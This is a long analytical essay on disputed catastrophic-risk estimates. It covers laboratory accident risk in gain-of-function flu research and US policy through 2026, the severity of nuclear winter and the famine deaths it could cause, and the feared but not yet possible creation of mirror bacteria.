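Suppose that without these measures 100 exposures would each have led to an infection, and that staff notice 90 of them. Oseltamivir prevents 80% of those 90 infections, leaving 18, which quarantine and reduced shedding make almost harmless. The ten workers whose exposure nobody noticed go home as usual, and their infections are as likely to spread as before. Leaving aside any effect of the vaccine, the three measures have lowered the risk about tenfold, whereas multiplying Fouchier's factors (5 × 100 × 100) gives a 50,000-fold reduction.

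Fouchier thought exposures were unlikely to go unnoticed because alarms and staff monitored the equipment. But Lipsitch and Inglesby cited a review reporting that most laboratory infections had no identifiable direct cause. They also described three incidents at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) in 2014 in which samples went to other laboratories, where the first laboratory's safeguards could not protect people. In two, staff removed anthrax bacteria or Ebola virus from high containment because they wrongly believed the samples were no longer infectious. In the third, they did not know that a flu sample contained H5N1.

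The calculation also counted some of the safeguards twice. Many of the workers in the accident reports had already received vaccines or prompt treatment, so the 0.2% partly reflected those protections. The simulation behind the second link already assumed that health authorities would respond to any infection they detected, and much of the remaining risk came from infections they missed or failed to contain. Lipsitch and Inglesby thought that vaccination and antivirals would reduce infectiousness by a factor of 5 to 8 at best, rather than 100.

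Fouchier (2015) later replied to the biosecurity researcher Lynn Klotz in *Reply to "Comments on Fouchier's Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time"*. He agreed that his factor of 10 needed further analysis, that vaccines were not readily available for some bird flu viruses, and that biosafety measures could not stop someone from deliberately removing a virus.

These objections make the figure of 33 billion years very hard to defend, but they do not confirm the 2014 estimate for a laboratory like Fouchier's. If we accept his factors of 10 for containment and 2.9 for vaccination, and use the tenfold reduction from the example above for everything that depends on noticing an exposure, the chance of a pandemic is between about one in 3 million and one in 240,000 per laboratory-year. With the 2014 death tolls, corrected for the likely misprint, the expected loss is between about 7 and 6,000 deaths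 a year for each laboratory. The lower end of this range is hundreds of times smaller than the lower end of Lipsitch and Inglesby's, but the risk is not negligible.

The total risk also depends on how many laboratories do the work. Klotz assumed 30 laboratories working for ten years, while Fouchier said there were far fewer. If each laboratory has a 0.01% to 0.1% chance of causing a pandemic each year, the chance of at least one pandemic over ten years is about 3% to 26% with 30 laboratories and about 0.6% to 6% with six.

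### Do the ferret results apply to people?

Fouchier argued that viruses adapted to ferrets would probably spread less well between people and might be less deadly to them. Researchers have often made a virus less harmful to humans by growing it in another species, and they made several vaccines this way. Lipsitch and Inglesby replied that he had earlier called his virus "probably one of the most dangerous viruses you can make". They also noted that the experiments were supposed to help predict which wild viruses threatened people.

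They illustrated the difficulty with an example in which only a quarter of the viruses made in such experiments are dangerous to humans. The risk from the research then falls to a quarter of the original estimate, but three quarters of the threats that health officials identified from the results would be false alarms. A weaker link between ferret results and danger to humans therefore lowers the estimated risk from accidents, but also makes the research less useful for surveillance.

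Fouchier also argued that the next pandemic was far more likely to come from nature. One natural pandemic every thirty years is a rate of about 3.3% a year, at least 30 times Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate for one laboratory. On its own, this comparison commits Hansson's sheer size fallacy, because nobody can choose between natural pandemics and laboratory ones. The comparison becomes relevant if the research helps prevent natural pandemics. If both kinds are equally deadly, a year of laboratory work with a 0.1% risk of causing a pandemic would offset that risk if it lowered the chance of a natural one by a total of 0.1 percentage points over time. Lipsitch and Inglesby thought other flu research could offer similar benefits with much less risk, so they considered only the additional benefit of these experiments relevant.

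### Severity as a number and as a reason for caution

Severity first entered the argument as the death toll in the third link. Fouchier considered the top of the range unrealistic. He argued that mild cases of H5N1 often go unrecorded, so the true death rate may be far below 60%, and that the ferrets that caught his virus through the air had survived. Lipsitch and Inglesby answered that there had been only six such ferrets, and that no deaths among six is consistent with a death rate of up to 46%. They also saw little evidence that doctors were missing many mild H5N1 cases. But even replacing 60% with 1% would lower the expected loss only by a factor of 60, so this disagreement matters much less than the one about probability.

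Lipsitch and Inglesby treated severity as a reason to distrust low probabilities. They wrote that using an arbitrary value of 10 or 100 for an unknown effect was inconsistent with the caution that high-consequence hazards call for. They also cited Ord and colleagues' work on the chance that a risk calculation is itself wrong. If there is a 1% chance that Fouchier's calculation is wrong and the true risk in that case is 0.01% per laboratory-year, the overall risk is at least one in a million per laboratory-year, more than 30,000 times his figure.

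That correction would be just as valid for a virus that caused a mild cold. The severity of a pandemic is a reason to check the calculation more carefully, but it does not make an error more likely. To avoid counting severity twice, it is better to estimate each link as accurately as possible, report the uncertainty, and apply caution when deciding whether to allow the research.

Fouchier complained in turn that critics presented "apocalyptic scenarios" as fact, such as Klotz's scenario of a pandemic that kills 140 million people. If that estimate is too high, it should be lowered, but a lower death toll would not make a laboratory infection any less likely.

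### The Gryphon assessment

During the funding pause, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) hired the consulting firm Gryphon Scientific to independently assess the risks and benefits, and NSABB (2016) used the assessment in preparing its advice. In *Risk and Benefit Analysis (RBA) of Gain of Function Research*, the firm's principal investigator, Casagrande (2016), explained that the eight-month study measured the *change* in risk compared with research on natural strains. It did not give an absolute probability of a pandemic because too much of the necessary data was missing.

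A relative result can help a funding agency decide which experiments deserve the most scrutiny, for example if a modified virus is ten times as risky as the natural strain. But it doesn't give the absolute risk of either virus, so Gryphon's assessment did not provide a way to tell whether Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate or Fouchier's was closer to the true risk.

### US policy from 2017 to 2026

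The government lifted the pause in December 2017 and introduced a framework for reviewing individual proposals. According to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*, the framework applied to enhanced versions of pathogens that were likely to be both highly transmissible and highly virulent in humans. A broader policy replaced it in 2024.

In May 2025 President Trump issued Executive Order 14292 on the safety and security of biological research. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) lists two notices the agency issued in the next two months to carry out the order, including one on terminating or suspending "dangerous gain-of-function research". The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), dated 20 July, then banned federal funding for such research. It states that the potential benefits of some research clearly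 do not outweigh the risks and that nobody should do it anywhere.

The ban applies to research that seeks, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving certain outcomes, such as making a pathogen more transmissible, and that "could result in significant negative societal consequences", according to Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*. As Mondaq summarises it, this definition depends on what the research might produce and how bad the effects could be, but does not mention the chance of an accident, which the whole 2015 exchange was about. A laboratory's safeguards may still matter for research that only potentially falls under the ban, because agencies can fund it after a review of its risks, benefits and safety plans.

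The policy is due to take effect in mid-November 2026. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* reported that the American Society for Microbiology warned that the policy's broad categories would make it harder to respond to outbreaks. The society's chief strategy officer wanted the government to invest in safer facilities and training instead.

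### Data that would narrow the gap

Better accident records would help most with the first link. Lipsitch and Inglesby asked the CDC to publish incidents by biosafety level, so that analysts could divide level 3 infections by level 3 laboratory-years. They also wanted individual laboratories to report losses, releases and thefts openly. Mandatory reporting would make the counts more complete, but analysts would also need to know how many hours people worked and with which pathogens. The 2026 policy adds monitoring and reporting duties for institutions that receive federal money, but this will help analysts estimate accident rates only if the results include hours worked and pathogens used.

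Regular blood tests of laboratory workers could reveal infections that nobody noticed. That would improve the count of infections and show how often drugs and quarantine would come too late, which is the source of much of the disagreement over the second link. Records of near misses would also help, because near misses are more common than infections and so the data would build up faster.

Fouchier's figure of one infection per 10 million person-years is too low for any feasible amount of data to confirm directly. By the rule for zero events, showing with 95% confidence that the rate is below that figure would take 30 million person-years without an infection, or 3 million years for a laboratory with ten people.

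## How many people would a nuclear winter kill?

The largest scientific disagreement about nuclear war is over its severity, whereas the dispute over flu laboratories was mainly about probability. Nuclear weapons exist, two have destroyed cities, and a war could start on any day. Blast, burns and radiation would kill people near the targets. Nuclear winter is the possibility that smoke from burning cities would also block enough sunlight to cool the Earth for years and ruin harvests, so that people would starve in countries that no bomb had hit. Predictions of its effects have ranged from few deaths outside the war zone to human extinction.

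### The chain from fire to famine

To estimate the death toll, scientists have to model each step in a chain of events. The warring countries choose their targets, and the more bombs they explode over cities, the more fuel there is to burn. The fires turn part of this fuel into soot. Hess (2020) explains in *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* that rain removes soot from the lowest layer of the atmosphere, but soot that reaches the stratosphere above it can block sunlight for years. To get there, soot must rise about 11 kilometres over Hamburg and 16 to 19 kilometres over India and Pakistan. With less sunlight, the ground cools, growing seasons shorten and crops fail. How many people then starve depends on how much food is left and who gets it.

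The early steps amount to a multiplication:

soot above the rain = area burned × fuel burned per square metre × share of that fuel that becomes soot × share of the soot that rises high enough

### The 1983 estimate

Scientists worried about dust from a nuclear war before smoke. According to the American Institute of Physics, the US Weather Bureau said in an unpublicized 1956 study that a nuclear war could conceivably raise enough dust to start an ice age. Reason's *Nuclear Winter* (1985) credits the term "nuclear winter" to Richard Turco, an atmospheric scientist who had read a study by Paul Crutzen and John Birks. Turco and four colleagues, including the astronomer Carl Sagan, published their calculations in *Science* in December 1983.

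Sagan (1983), in *Nuclear War and Climatic Catastrophe*, summarised the results for general readers. The main scenario was a war of 5,000 megatons and 10,400 explosions, with a fifth of the explosive power falling on urban or industrial targets. His figures for the city fires give the following amounts of smoke:

| | Area burned | Fuel burned per square metre | Share that becomes smoke | Smoke |
|---|---|---|---|---|
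| Inner cities | 12,000 km² | 100 kg | 1.1% | 13 million tonnes |
| Suburbs | 230,000 km² | 15 kg | 3.6% | 124 million tonnes |

Sagan put the threshold for severe climatic effects at very roughly 100 million tonnes of smoke. The two rows add up to 137 million tonnes, nine tenths of it from suburbs. If the suburbs had produced a third less smoke than he assumed, the total would have fallen just below the threshold.

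Sagan gave the example of a predicted 40 °C fall in northern inland temperatures, when a fall of 12 to 15 °C would be enough to wipe out American wheat and corn. He thought the most striking result was that a much smaller war could also be devastating. In one scenario, 100 megatons, less than 1% of the world's arsenals, set fire to the centres of 100 cities.

The model was one-dimensional, so smoke could move up and down but not sideways. Sagan expected winds to reduce the cooling by about 30%, but he left this out as a margin of safety. He also left out two effects that could have made the cold last longer, so the published figure was not a best estimate.

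### Nuclear autumn

Later models let the smoke spread sideways and included the warming effect of the oceans. In *Nuclear winter reappraised*, Thompson and Schneider (1986) argued that the cooling would be milder, a prediction that became known as "nuclear autumn". That name can make the danger seem too small. By Sagan's figures, a cooling of just 1 °C would nearly end wheat growing in Canada, so people could starve even without freezing darkness.

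The amount of smoke was still very uncertain. *Uncertainties in the smoke source term for 'nuclear winter' studies* (1986) found that published estimates were consistent with either minor or massive effects on the climate. The National Research Council, part of the US National Academies, called nuclear winter a "clear possibility" and thought the effects were about as likely to be worse than the council's main estimate as they were to be milder.

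Some critics were much more definite. *The Melting of 'Nuclear Winter'* (Seitz, 1986), published in the *Wall Street Journal*, declared that the theory had been "laid to rest". This went beyond the evidence, which still allowed for effects ranging from minor to massive. Other critics objected to how scientists had presented the idea. *The 'Nuclear Winter' Meltdown* (2016), a hostile blog post, quotes George Rathjens of MIT calling nuclear winter the worst misrepresentation of science to the public that he could remember.

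Seitz opened with Sagan's remark that "apocalyptic predictions require, to be taken seriously, higher standards of evidence". This is a reasonable rule for deciding what to believe, but using it to decide when to take precautions would be an example of Hansson's proof-seeking fallacy, and Germany's constitutional court took the opposite view in the collider case.

### A hundred bombs on India and Pakistan

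In 2007, Alan Robock of Rutgers University and his colleagues returned to the question with a modern climate model in *Climatic consequences of regional nuclear conflicts*. They simulated a war with 100 Hiroshima-sized bombs, less than 0.03% of the explosive power in the world's arsenals. The simulated cooling was smaller than in the 1980s studies of superpower wars, but it lasted longer because strong subtropical sunlight heated the smoke, which rose high into the stratosphere.

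*Multidecadal global cooling and unprecedented ozone loss following a regional nuclear conflict* (Mills and colleagues, 2014) modelled a war in which India and Pakistan each explode 50 such bombs. It found that the resulting 5 million tonnes of soot would bring the coldest average surface temperatures in 1,000 years. The soot would also destroy 20% to 50% of the ozone over populated areas, exposing living things to more ultraviolet light.

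A group at Los Alamos National Laboratory, where scientists designed the first atomic bombs, studied the same war with the same climate model and found no nuclear winter. Reisner and colleagues (2018), in *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange*, simulated the fires themselves instead of assuming how high the soot would rise. Hess compares the two studies:

| | Mills's group | Los Alamos group |
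|---|---|---|
| Type of fire | Firestorm, as at Hiroshima | Mass fire in a suburb of Atlanta |
| Soot | 5 million tonnes | About 3.7 million tonnes |
| Starting height | About 9 to 13.5 km | Mostly below 9 km |
| Soot reaching the stratosphere | 60–70% within weeks | A relatively small amount |
| Main effects | More than a decade | A few years |

The Los Alamos group also ran the climate model with 5 million tonnes of soot starting between 9 and 13 kilometres up and got results similar to the earlier ones, so the disagreement is almost entirely about the fires. The soot that started higher took 8.4 years to fall to 37% of its original mass, compared with 4.2 years for the soot from the simulated fires. At those rates, 30% of the higher soot would remain after ten years, compared with 9% of the soot from the simulated fires.

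Robock's group objected in 2019 that the Atlanta suburb contained too little fuel for a firestorm. They calculated that it had between 1.4 and 9.1 kilograms per square metre, depending on the area counted, while a firestorm needs about 40. All the Indian and Pakistani cities in the scenario exceed that level. They also criticised the simulation for using dry, stable air, because moisture condensing in a smoke cloud releases heat and can push the smoke higher. The simulated fire lasted only 40 minutes, whereas the fires at Hiroshima and Hamburg burned for hours.

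The Los Alamos group pointed to satellite images suggesting that cities in India and Pakistan are mostly concrete, and argued that a blast can bury fuel under rubble, where it smoulders for lack of oxygen. It also made some assumptions that favoured more soot, such as that all the carbon in the burning fuel would become soot. The group answered the criticism about fuel with two new simulations, using 40 and 720 kilograms of fuel per square metre, but the dispute continued.

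A third study, *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange*, modelled individual smoke plumes as well as the global climate. According to ZME Science, it found a cooling of 1 to 1.5 °C if the bombs set fire to dense city centres, and little or none if they burned only suburbs. This suggests the groups disagree largely because they assumed different amounts of fuel. If so, Robock's group has the stronger case about a war that targets crowded cities, because a thinly built American suburb does not represent such cities well. But it is still unclear how much of a dense city's fuel would burn under rubble.

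### From soot to starvation

In 2022 Lili Xia, a climate scientist at Rutgers, and her colleagues, including Robock, extended the calculation to include deaths. They put six amounts of soot into a climate model, then used the resulting changes in temperature, rain and sunlight in models of crops and fisheries. The five smallest amounts correspond to wars between India and Pakistan, and the largest to a war involving the United States, its allies, Russia and China.

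| Soot (million tonnes) | Weapons | Direct deaths | People without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million |
| 16 | 250 of 15 kilotons | 52 million | 926 million |
| 27 | 250 of 50 kilotons | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 37 | 250 of 100 kilotons | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 47 | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

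The average temperature over farmland fell by at most 1.5 °C with the least soot and 14.8 °C with the most. Calories from the main crops fell by 7% over the first five years in the smallest scenario and by around 90% in the third and fourth years of the largest. Fishing could not make up the difference, since wild sea fish provide only about 0.5% of the world's calories.

The last column of the table also depends on assumptions about how people would behave. Xia and her colleagues assumed that people would use up all stored food in the first year, that international trade in food would stop, and that half the grain now fed to animals would go to people. They also assumed that each country would then give enough food to survive to as many people as possible, and none to everyone else.

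The predicted death toll depends heavily on these assumptions. If people ate all the crops now fed to livestock, wasted no food at home and shared what remained equally around the world, there would be enough for everyone even with 47 million tonnes of soot. The same amount of soot could therefore lead to 2.5 billion deaths from famine or, in principle, none, so much of the predicted toll depends on politics. Equal sharing is very unlikely, given that more than 700 million people were undernourished in 2020, when the world had plenty of food.

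In the smallest scenario, the end of trade may matter more than the cold. By the same study's figures, countries relying on their own harvests could feed only 94.8% of the world's people even without war or cooling. That leaves about 350 million without food, more than the 255 million in the table. The table's figure is lower because it assumes people eat some of the animal feed.

The study said that more than 5 billion people *could* die in the largest war. Scientific American's *Nuclear War Could Spark Global Famine* described this as a worst case, but the headline of CBS News' *Nuclear war between the U.S. and Russia* said that such a war *would* kill that many. CBS also said that temperatures would fall by 34.7 °F in the smallest scenario, but the 1.5 °C fall equals 2.7 °F. CBS apparently added 32 degrees, which is correct when converting a thermometer reading but not a difference between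 two readings.

### The 2025 review and the UN panel

At Congress's request, the National Academies independently reviewed this research in *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025). The committee did no modelling of its own and gave no death toll. It judged scientists' ability to simulate the climate system "relatively robust", but found that much less is understood about how countries would use the weapons, how the fires would behave, how ecosystems would respond, and what societies would do. Past city fires may be a poor guide to future ones, because building materials and contents have changed.

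Uncertainty builds up along the chain, so a bad estimate of how much soot enters the atmosphere makes the final result unreliable even if the climate model is very good. As a simplified example, suppose five quantities are multiplied together and each could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction. If the errors are independent, the result is typically off by a factor of about five (2 to the power of √5). If all five err in the same direction, it is off by a factor of 32.

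The committee proposed four scenarios for future research, with 2,000, 400, 150 and one warhead. It thought a country would probably use about half its arsenal and keep the rest in reserve. Xia's largest war uses 4,400 weapons, more than twice as many as the committee's largest scenario. The committee also recommended that different research groups run their models on the same scenarios and compare the results. It advised focusing less on extreme cases and more on the "realm of possible outcomes", according to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*.

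The study did not cover radioactive fallout, but a United Nations panel will. The UN's disarmament office (UNODA) says in *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War* that the General Assembly set up the panel in December 2024 to study the physical effects and social consequences of a nuclear war, including radiation, over days to decades. UNA-UK, a British charity that supports the UN, reported that 144 countries voted for the panel, while Britain, France and Russia voted against it. Human Rights Now's *Report on the Side Event at the 2026 NPT Review Conference II* (2026) records that the panel's 21 members first met in September 2025 and held a public consultation in New York on 30 April 2026. UNODA listed two further sessions in Geneva for September 2026. The panel's report is due in 2027 and would be the first UN study of this kind since 1988.

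### Billions of deaths or the end of humanity

There is substantial evidence that billions *could* die, though the toll would depend on how large the war was and on what people did afterwards. The evidence includes crop models and some real events. The eruption of Tambora in 1815 cooled the world by about 1 °C and caused the "year without a summer" in Europe and America. Recent wildfires in Canada and Australia have shown that sunlight can lift smoke high into the stratosphere. However, their soot came to at most 20,000 tonnes, a tiny fraction of the amount used in models of a nuclear war.

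A high death toll is weak evidence that a nuclear winter would cause extinction. The toll depends mostly on what happens where most people live, but extinction would require everyone to die even in the places that fare best. In the largest war Xia models, 5.3 billion of the 6.7 billion people in the model run out of food. Even if none of the 360 million direct deaths overlap with those, about a billion people are still alive after two years. Australia does much better than most countries because its wheat survives, and New Zealand also suffers less.

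More people would die after the second year, since harvests would be at their lowest in the third and fourth years and the cold would last about a decade. The model leaves out extra ultraviolet light, radioactive contamination and shortages of fuel and fertiliser, which could raise the death toll. It also leaves out hardier crops, greenhouses and foods that need little light, such as mushrooms, which could lower it. To show that extinction is likely, someone would have to explain why no group anywhere could feed itself for that decade, and the famine study does not do this.

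Sagan raised the possibility of human extinction partly because he thought smoke would cross the equator. He also worried that cold, radiation and ultraviolet light might do more damage together than separately, perhaps in ways nobody had thought of. That is a reason to study how they interact, but until someone describes such an effect, it is possible only in the sense that nobody has ruled it out. Sagan expected temperatures to recover within months or a few years, without a new ice age.

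Some campaigners still treat extinction as settled. Masao Tomonaga, a doctor who survived the bombing of Nagasaki and is a deputy chair of the UN panel, told reporters at its first meeting that the panel hoped to show "that a nuclear war would annihilate the human race", according to The Japan Times. The panel has yet to report its findings. Hundreds of millions of deaths would be reason enough to prevent a nuclear war, even if humanity survived it.

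### Does a worse war become less likely?

Hawks and doves both used the predicted severity of nuclear winter to support their positions on nuclear policy. Sagan argued for cutting arsenals until they could not cause a nuclear winter, and *Reason* reported that he wanted fewer than 1,000 warheads in total. *Nuclear Strategy and Nuclear Winter*, a 1991 review by Rueter and Kalil, reports that hawks used the same science to argue for more limited nuclear attacks, new weapons with less effect on the environment, and missile defences, while doves used it to argue for disarmament or for deterrence through the threat of mutual destruction.

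The deterrence argument was that nobody would start a war certain to ruin their own country. The Harvard Crimson quoted Sagan as saying that "the attacked nation need not lift a finger" for the aggressor to suffer retribution. But the newspaper also pointed out that if a large nuclear attack is suicidal, an American threat to launch one in defence of Western Europe becomes less believable. That could make a conventional war there more likely.

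In Xia's largest war, famine raises the death toll about sixteenfold, from 360 million to as much as 5.7 billion. For severity to reduce the expected loss in this way, the fear of famine would have to make such a war less than a sixteenth as likely. Nobody has measured how much that fear deters, and it would do little to prevent a war that began with a false alarm or a communications failure.

Deterrence also depends on what leaders believe, but their beliefs don't change what the smoke would do or how many people it would kill. If nuclear winter is real and leaders doubt it, the extra deaths come with no extra deterrence. Fear of nuclear winter might prevent a war even if it is not real, so the idea's usefulness for keeping the peace doesn't show whether it is true.

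Doubts about nuclear winter don't make the direct effects of nuclear war any less deadly. Sagan cited estimates of several hundred million to 1.1 billion deaths from the direct effects of a major war. Even if the Los Alamos group is entirely right about the soot, the bombs in its scenario would still kill about 27 million people by Xia's estimate. When Seitz put the theory alongside the "Energy Crisis" and the "Population Bomb", a reader could easily have concluded, wrongly, that the danger as a whole had passed.

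### The probability of nuclear war

There is no agreed estimate of the probability of nuclear war. Onmanorama's *UN panel to examine effects of nuclear war* (2025) stated that the risk is higher than at any time since the depths of the Cold War but gave no number, and the Doomsday Clock does not provide one either.

The historical record doesn't narrow the range much. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. By the rule for zero events (3/N), about 80 years without such a war is consistent with an annual chance of one anywhere from zero to just under 4%. Over a century, that gives a chance between zero and 98%. The rule also treats each year as a trial under the same conditions, but the weapons, the leaders and the number of nuclear-armed countries all changed over those 80 years.

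An estimate would also have to specify how many weapons were used and on what targets. One warhead used at sea and 4,400 used on cities would both count as nuclear war, but only the second could cause a famine that killed billions. The probability of that famine therefore depends on how likely a small war is to grow into a large one. Sagan wrote that even most military planners thought a small nuclear war would be almost impossible to contain, though no one has ever had to contain one.

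## Mirror bacteria: a harm thought to be years away

No mirror bacterium exists yet, so one cannot hurt anyone now, whereas a nuclear war could start on any day. The scientists who most fear mirror bacteria think nobody is likely to be able to build one before the mid-2030s, but they still want governments to act now. This case is therefore about imminence, and whether a harm that is years away can be a reason to hurry.

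### What a mirror bacterium would be

Many of the molecules in living things could exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like a left and a right hand. Life on Earth almost always uses only one form of each. Its DNA is right-handed, and the amino acids in its proteins are left-handed. In a mirror bacterium, all of these molecules would be reversed.

On its own, with nutrients it could use, a mirror bacterium would behave just like the ordinary bacterium it copied. But it would interact differently with other organisms, because much of biology depends on molecules fitting together. In Think Global Health, two of the scientists who raised the alarm compared the mismatch to putting a left hand into a right-handed glove. Immune systems rely heavily on molecular fit to recognise bacteria, so they might respond weakly to a mirror bacterium or not at all.

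Ordinary bacteria often get through small breaks in the skin, gut or lungs, and a healthy immune system usually kills them. A mirror bacterium that met little immune resistance might keep multiplying inside the body. It might also infect an unusually wide range of species, since it would not need special adaptations to get past each one's defences. Outside the body, the viruses that kill ordinary bacteria could not infect it, and amoebae and other predators might be unable to digest it.

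Evolution cannot turn existing life into mirror life, because it works in small steps and all the molecules would have to flip at the same time. So there is no natural experiment like the cosmic rays in the collider dispute, and no accident record like the one for flu laboratories. Scientists have to reason from the behaviour of single mirror molecules and from what they know of ordinary bacteria.

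### The warning of December 2024

*Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024) appeared in *Science* with a technical report of about 300 pages. Its 38 authors included two Nobel laureates and several researchers who had hoped to create mirror bacteria themselves. Most began as sceptics of the warning. That makes it hard to accuse them of exaggerating to promote their own work, though it is not evidence about the biology.

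Their claims differ a good deal in strength from one question to the next:

| Question | Claim | Confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | Scientists could build a mirror bacterium after major technical advances | Fairly high, though it would be harder than any biological engineering so far |
| Time | The capability is at least a decade away | "Likely" |
| Likelihood | Mirror bacteria would evade many immune defences and predators | "Likely" |
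| | They would invade many ecosystems around the world | "Cannot rule out" |
| Severity | Lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans | Plausible, from an analysis that is "necessarily uncertain" |

The article gives no probability of catastrophe. Estimating one would require judging how likely people are to build a mirror bacterium once they can, how likely it is to get out of the laboratory, and how likely it then is to spread and kill widely. IFLScience quoted Michael Kay, a biochemist in the group, as saying that they did not have enough information for a definitive estimate of the risk.

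The warning rests on more than "cannot rule out", which is the loosest sense of "possible". Adamala and colleagues explain how the harm would come about, and experiments support part of the explanation. Enzymes do not easily cut mirror proteins into the fragments that immune cells use to recognise an invader, and mirror proteins do not reliably trigger antibodies. The case for a ban also depends on mirror bacteria having little benefit. Their main practical use would be to manufacture mirror molecules, which chemists can make in other ways.

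On severity, they stress that the harm would be irreversible. Mirror antibiotics or resistant crops might protect some people and places, but nobody could deploy them across whole ecosystems while the bacteria spread and evolved. Even releasing mirror viruses to attack the bacteria would have "little realistic prospect" of averting the damage, according to the technical report, as quoted by Hanks in The Debrief. The report expected some vulnerable species to be at risk of extinction.

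The Scientist's headline, *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth*, went well beyond this. In the article, David Relman, a Stanford immunologist and one of the 38, spoke of widespread extinctions and a pandemic "of unprecedented scale", which would be terrible but would leave a great deal alive. The *Science* article does not claim that humanity would die out either. As with nuclear winter, a claim of human extinction would need a separate argument about the people best able to protect themselves.

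### How far away is it?

"At least a decade" is only a lower limit, so it could mean a century. Later estimates also gave an upper limit. The two members of the group who wrote in Think Global Health in 2025 estimated 10 to 30 years, and The Scientist reported the same range and a cost of about half a billion dollars. *The story of mirror life* (2025) says estimates vary from 10 to 50 years, depending on how many of the steps are difficult. Jack Szostak, a chemist in the group, said there that it was probably quite some way off, but added, "If there are only a few hard parts, who knows?"

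These ranges differ only after the first ten years. Suppose, for illustration, that the capability is equally likely to arrive at any time within each range, counting from December 2024. The chance that it arrives before the end of 2034 is then zero under both ranges. The chance that it arrives by the end of 2039 is 25% under the range of 10 to 30 years and 12.5% under the range of 10 to 50.

These figures are estimates of when scientists could build a mirror bacterium if someone funded the work, not of when a catastrophe would happen. Nobody has to fund it. Unlike an asteroid, which will hit or miss whatever people decide, mirror bacteria will exist only if someone decides to build them.

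Estimates stated as a number of years away also go out of date without anyone noticing. In March 2026, the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Mirror Life* still described the capability as at least a decade away. Taken literally, this moves the earliest date from the end of 2034 to early 2036. The board may have thought progress was slower than expected, or it may have just repeated the familiar phrase. Giving a calendar year would have made clear whether the estimate had changed.

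### Would it survive, and would it cause disease?

A mirror bacterium would probably struggle to find food in many places. Human cells cannot use left-handed glucose, and for the same reason a mirror bacterium could not readily use the right-handed glucose common in nature. Adamala and colleagues accept this disadvantage but reply that some nutrients have no handedness. Many ordinary bacteria can live on these alone, and natural environments, including animals' bodies, contain enough of them for common bacteria to grow.

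A slow-growing population can still increase if few of its members die. In an invented example, an ordinary bacterium doubles its numbers each day, but predators and viruses destroy half of them, so its population stays level. A mirror bacterium whose population grows by only 40% a day before losses, and loses 10% to predators, would increase by 26% a day (1.4 × 0.9 = 1.26). If the losses were 30%, its population would shrink by 2% a day (1.4 × 0.7 = 0.98) and eventually disappear.

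The answer therefore depends on the balance between two rates, much as it did for the ignition of the atmosphere. The physicists found that the fire would go out even under the worst assumptions about each quantity, but nobody has shown anything similar for mirror bacteria. The objection about nutrients is a good reason to doubt that the bacteria would spread everywhere, but it does not show that they could not spread at all.

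The immune response is just as uncertain. The experiments on mirror proteins did not involve living bacteria, which multiply and release many other substances. An immune system might recognise some of these substances or react to the damage the bacteria cause. At a US National Academies workshop in September 2025, participants differed widely about how immune systems would respond and disagreed about whether mirror cells could survive in nature. National Academies' *Mirror Image Biology* (2026), the proceedings of the workshop, lists a lack of evidence for assessing the threat among the speakers' main points.

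Someone could settle both questions by making a mirror bacterium and testing it, but that would create the danger they were trying to measure. Safer tests would give partial answers. Speakers at the workshop suggested exposing animals, or small lab-grown tissue models, to mirror components that could not reproduce.

This kind of uncertainty favours neither side until someone decides who has to produce the evidence. Adamala and colleagues put the burden of proof on anyone who wants to build mirror life. This is easier to defend here than it would be for a useful technology, because a mistaken ban on mirror bacteria would do very little harm, though a mistaken ban on mirror molecules would do more.

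### The cost to useful research

Mirror molecules make good drugs because the body is slow to break them down and the immune system largely ignores them. *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it*, a Straits Times article by writers at the National University of Singapore, gives the example of etelcalcetide, a drug for dialysis patients built almost entirely from right-handed amino acids. More than 20 approved medicines contain at least one such amino acid. Researchers have also made probes for medical tests from mirror DNA and RNA.

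Adamala and colleagues recommended no new restrictions on this work, since a molecule that cannot reproduce cannot spread or evolve. They wanted to forbid research aimed at creating mirror bacteria, and to prevent anyone from producing a complete set of mirror genes or proteins. They also suggested that governments consider monitoring purchases of some mirror building blocks.

The exemption does not remove the conflict, because some of the techniques that make better drugs could also bring mirror bacteria closer. At the National Academies workshop, Andrew Ellington suggested that a red line might be a mirror version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins. Joel Schneider, another participant, pointed out that large technical obstacles might still remain between a mirror ribosome and a living mirror cell. If he is right, banning mirror ribosomes would give up useful research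 for little extra safety. The Straits Times reported that scientists had not agreed on where to draw the line.

### Meetings and rules in 2025 and 2026

Scientists have largely accepted the narrower proposal not to create mirror life. After a meeting at Asilomar, California, in February 2025, nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a statement that nobody should create it unless future research convincingly showed that it would not pose severe risks. Members of the group wrote in Think Global Health that they knew of no scientist who still aimed to create it.

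In a brief published on 9 March 2026, the UN Scientific Advisory Board, which advises the Secretary-General, called the risks of self-replicating mirror life "extraordinarily high" and proposed a global forum to define red lines. UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee also joined the call for a precautionary worldwide moratorium, according to The Straits Times.

If these bodies all relied on the 2024 analysis, the agreement among so many of them is less informative than it looks. The National Academies workshop is useful partly because its speakers disagreed in public. The Mirror Biology Dialogues Fund, a non-profit whose advisory committee consists of 11 authors of the *Science* article, requested the workshop, but the proceedings include doubts about the article's main claims.

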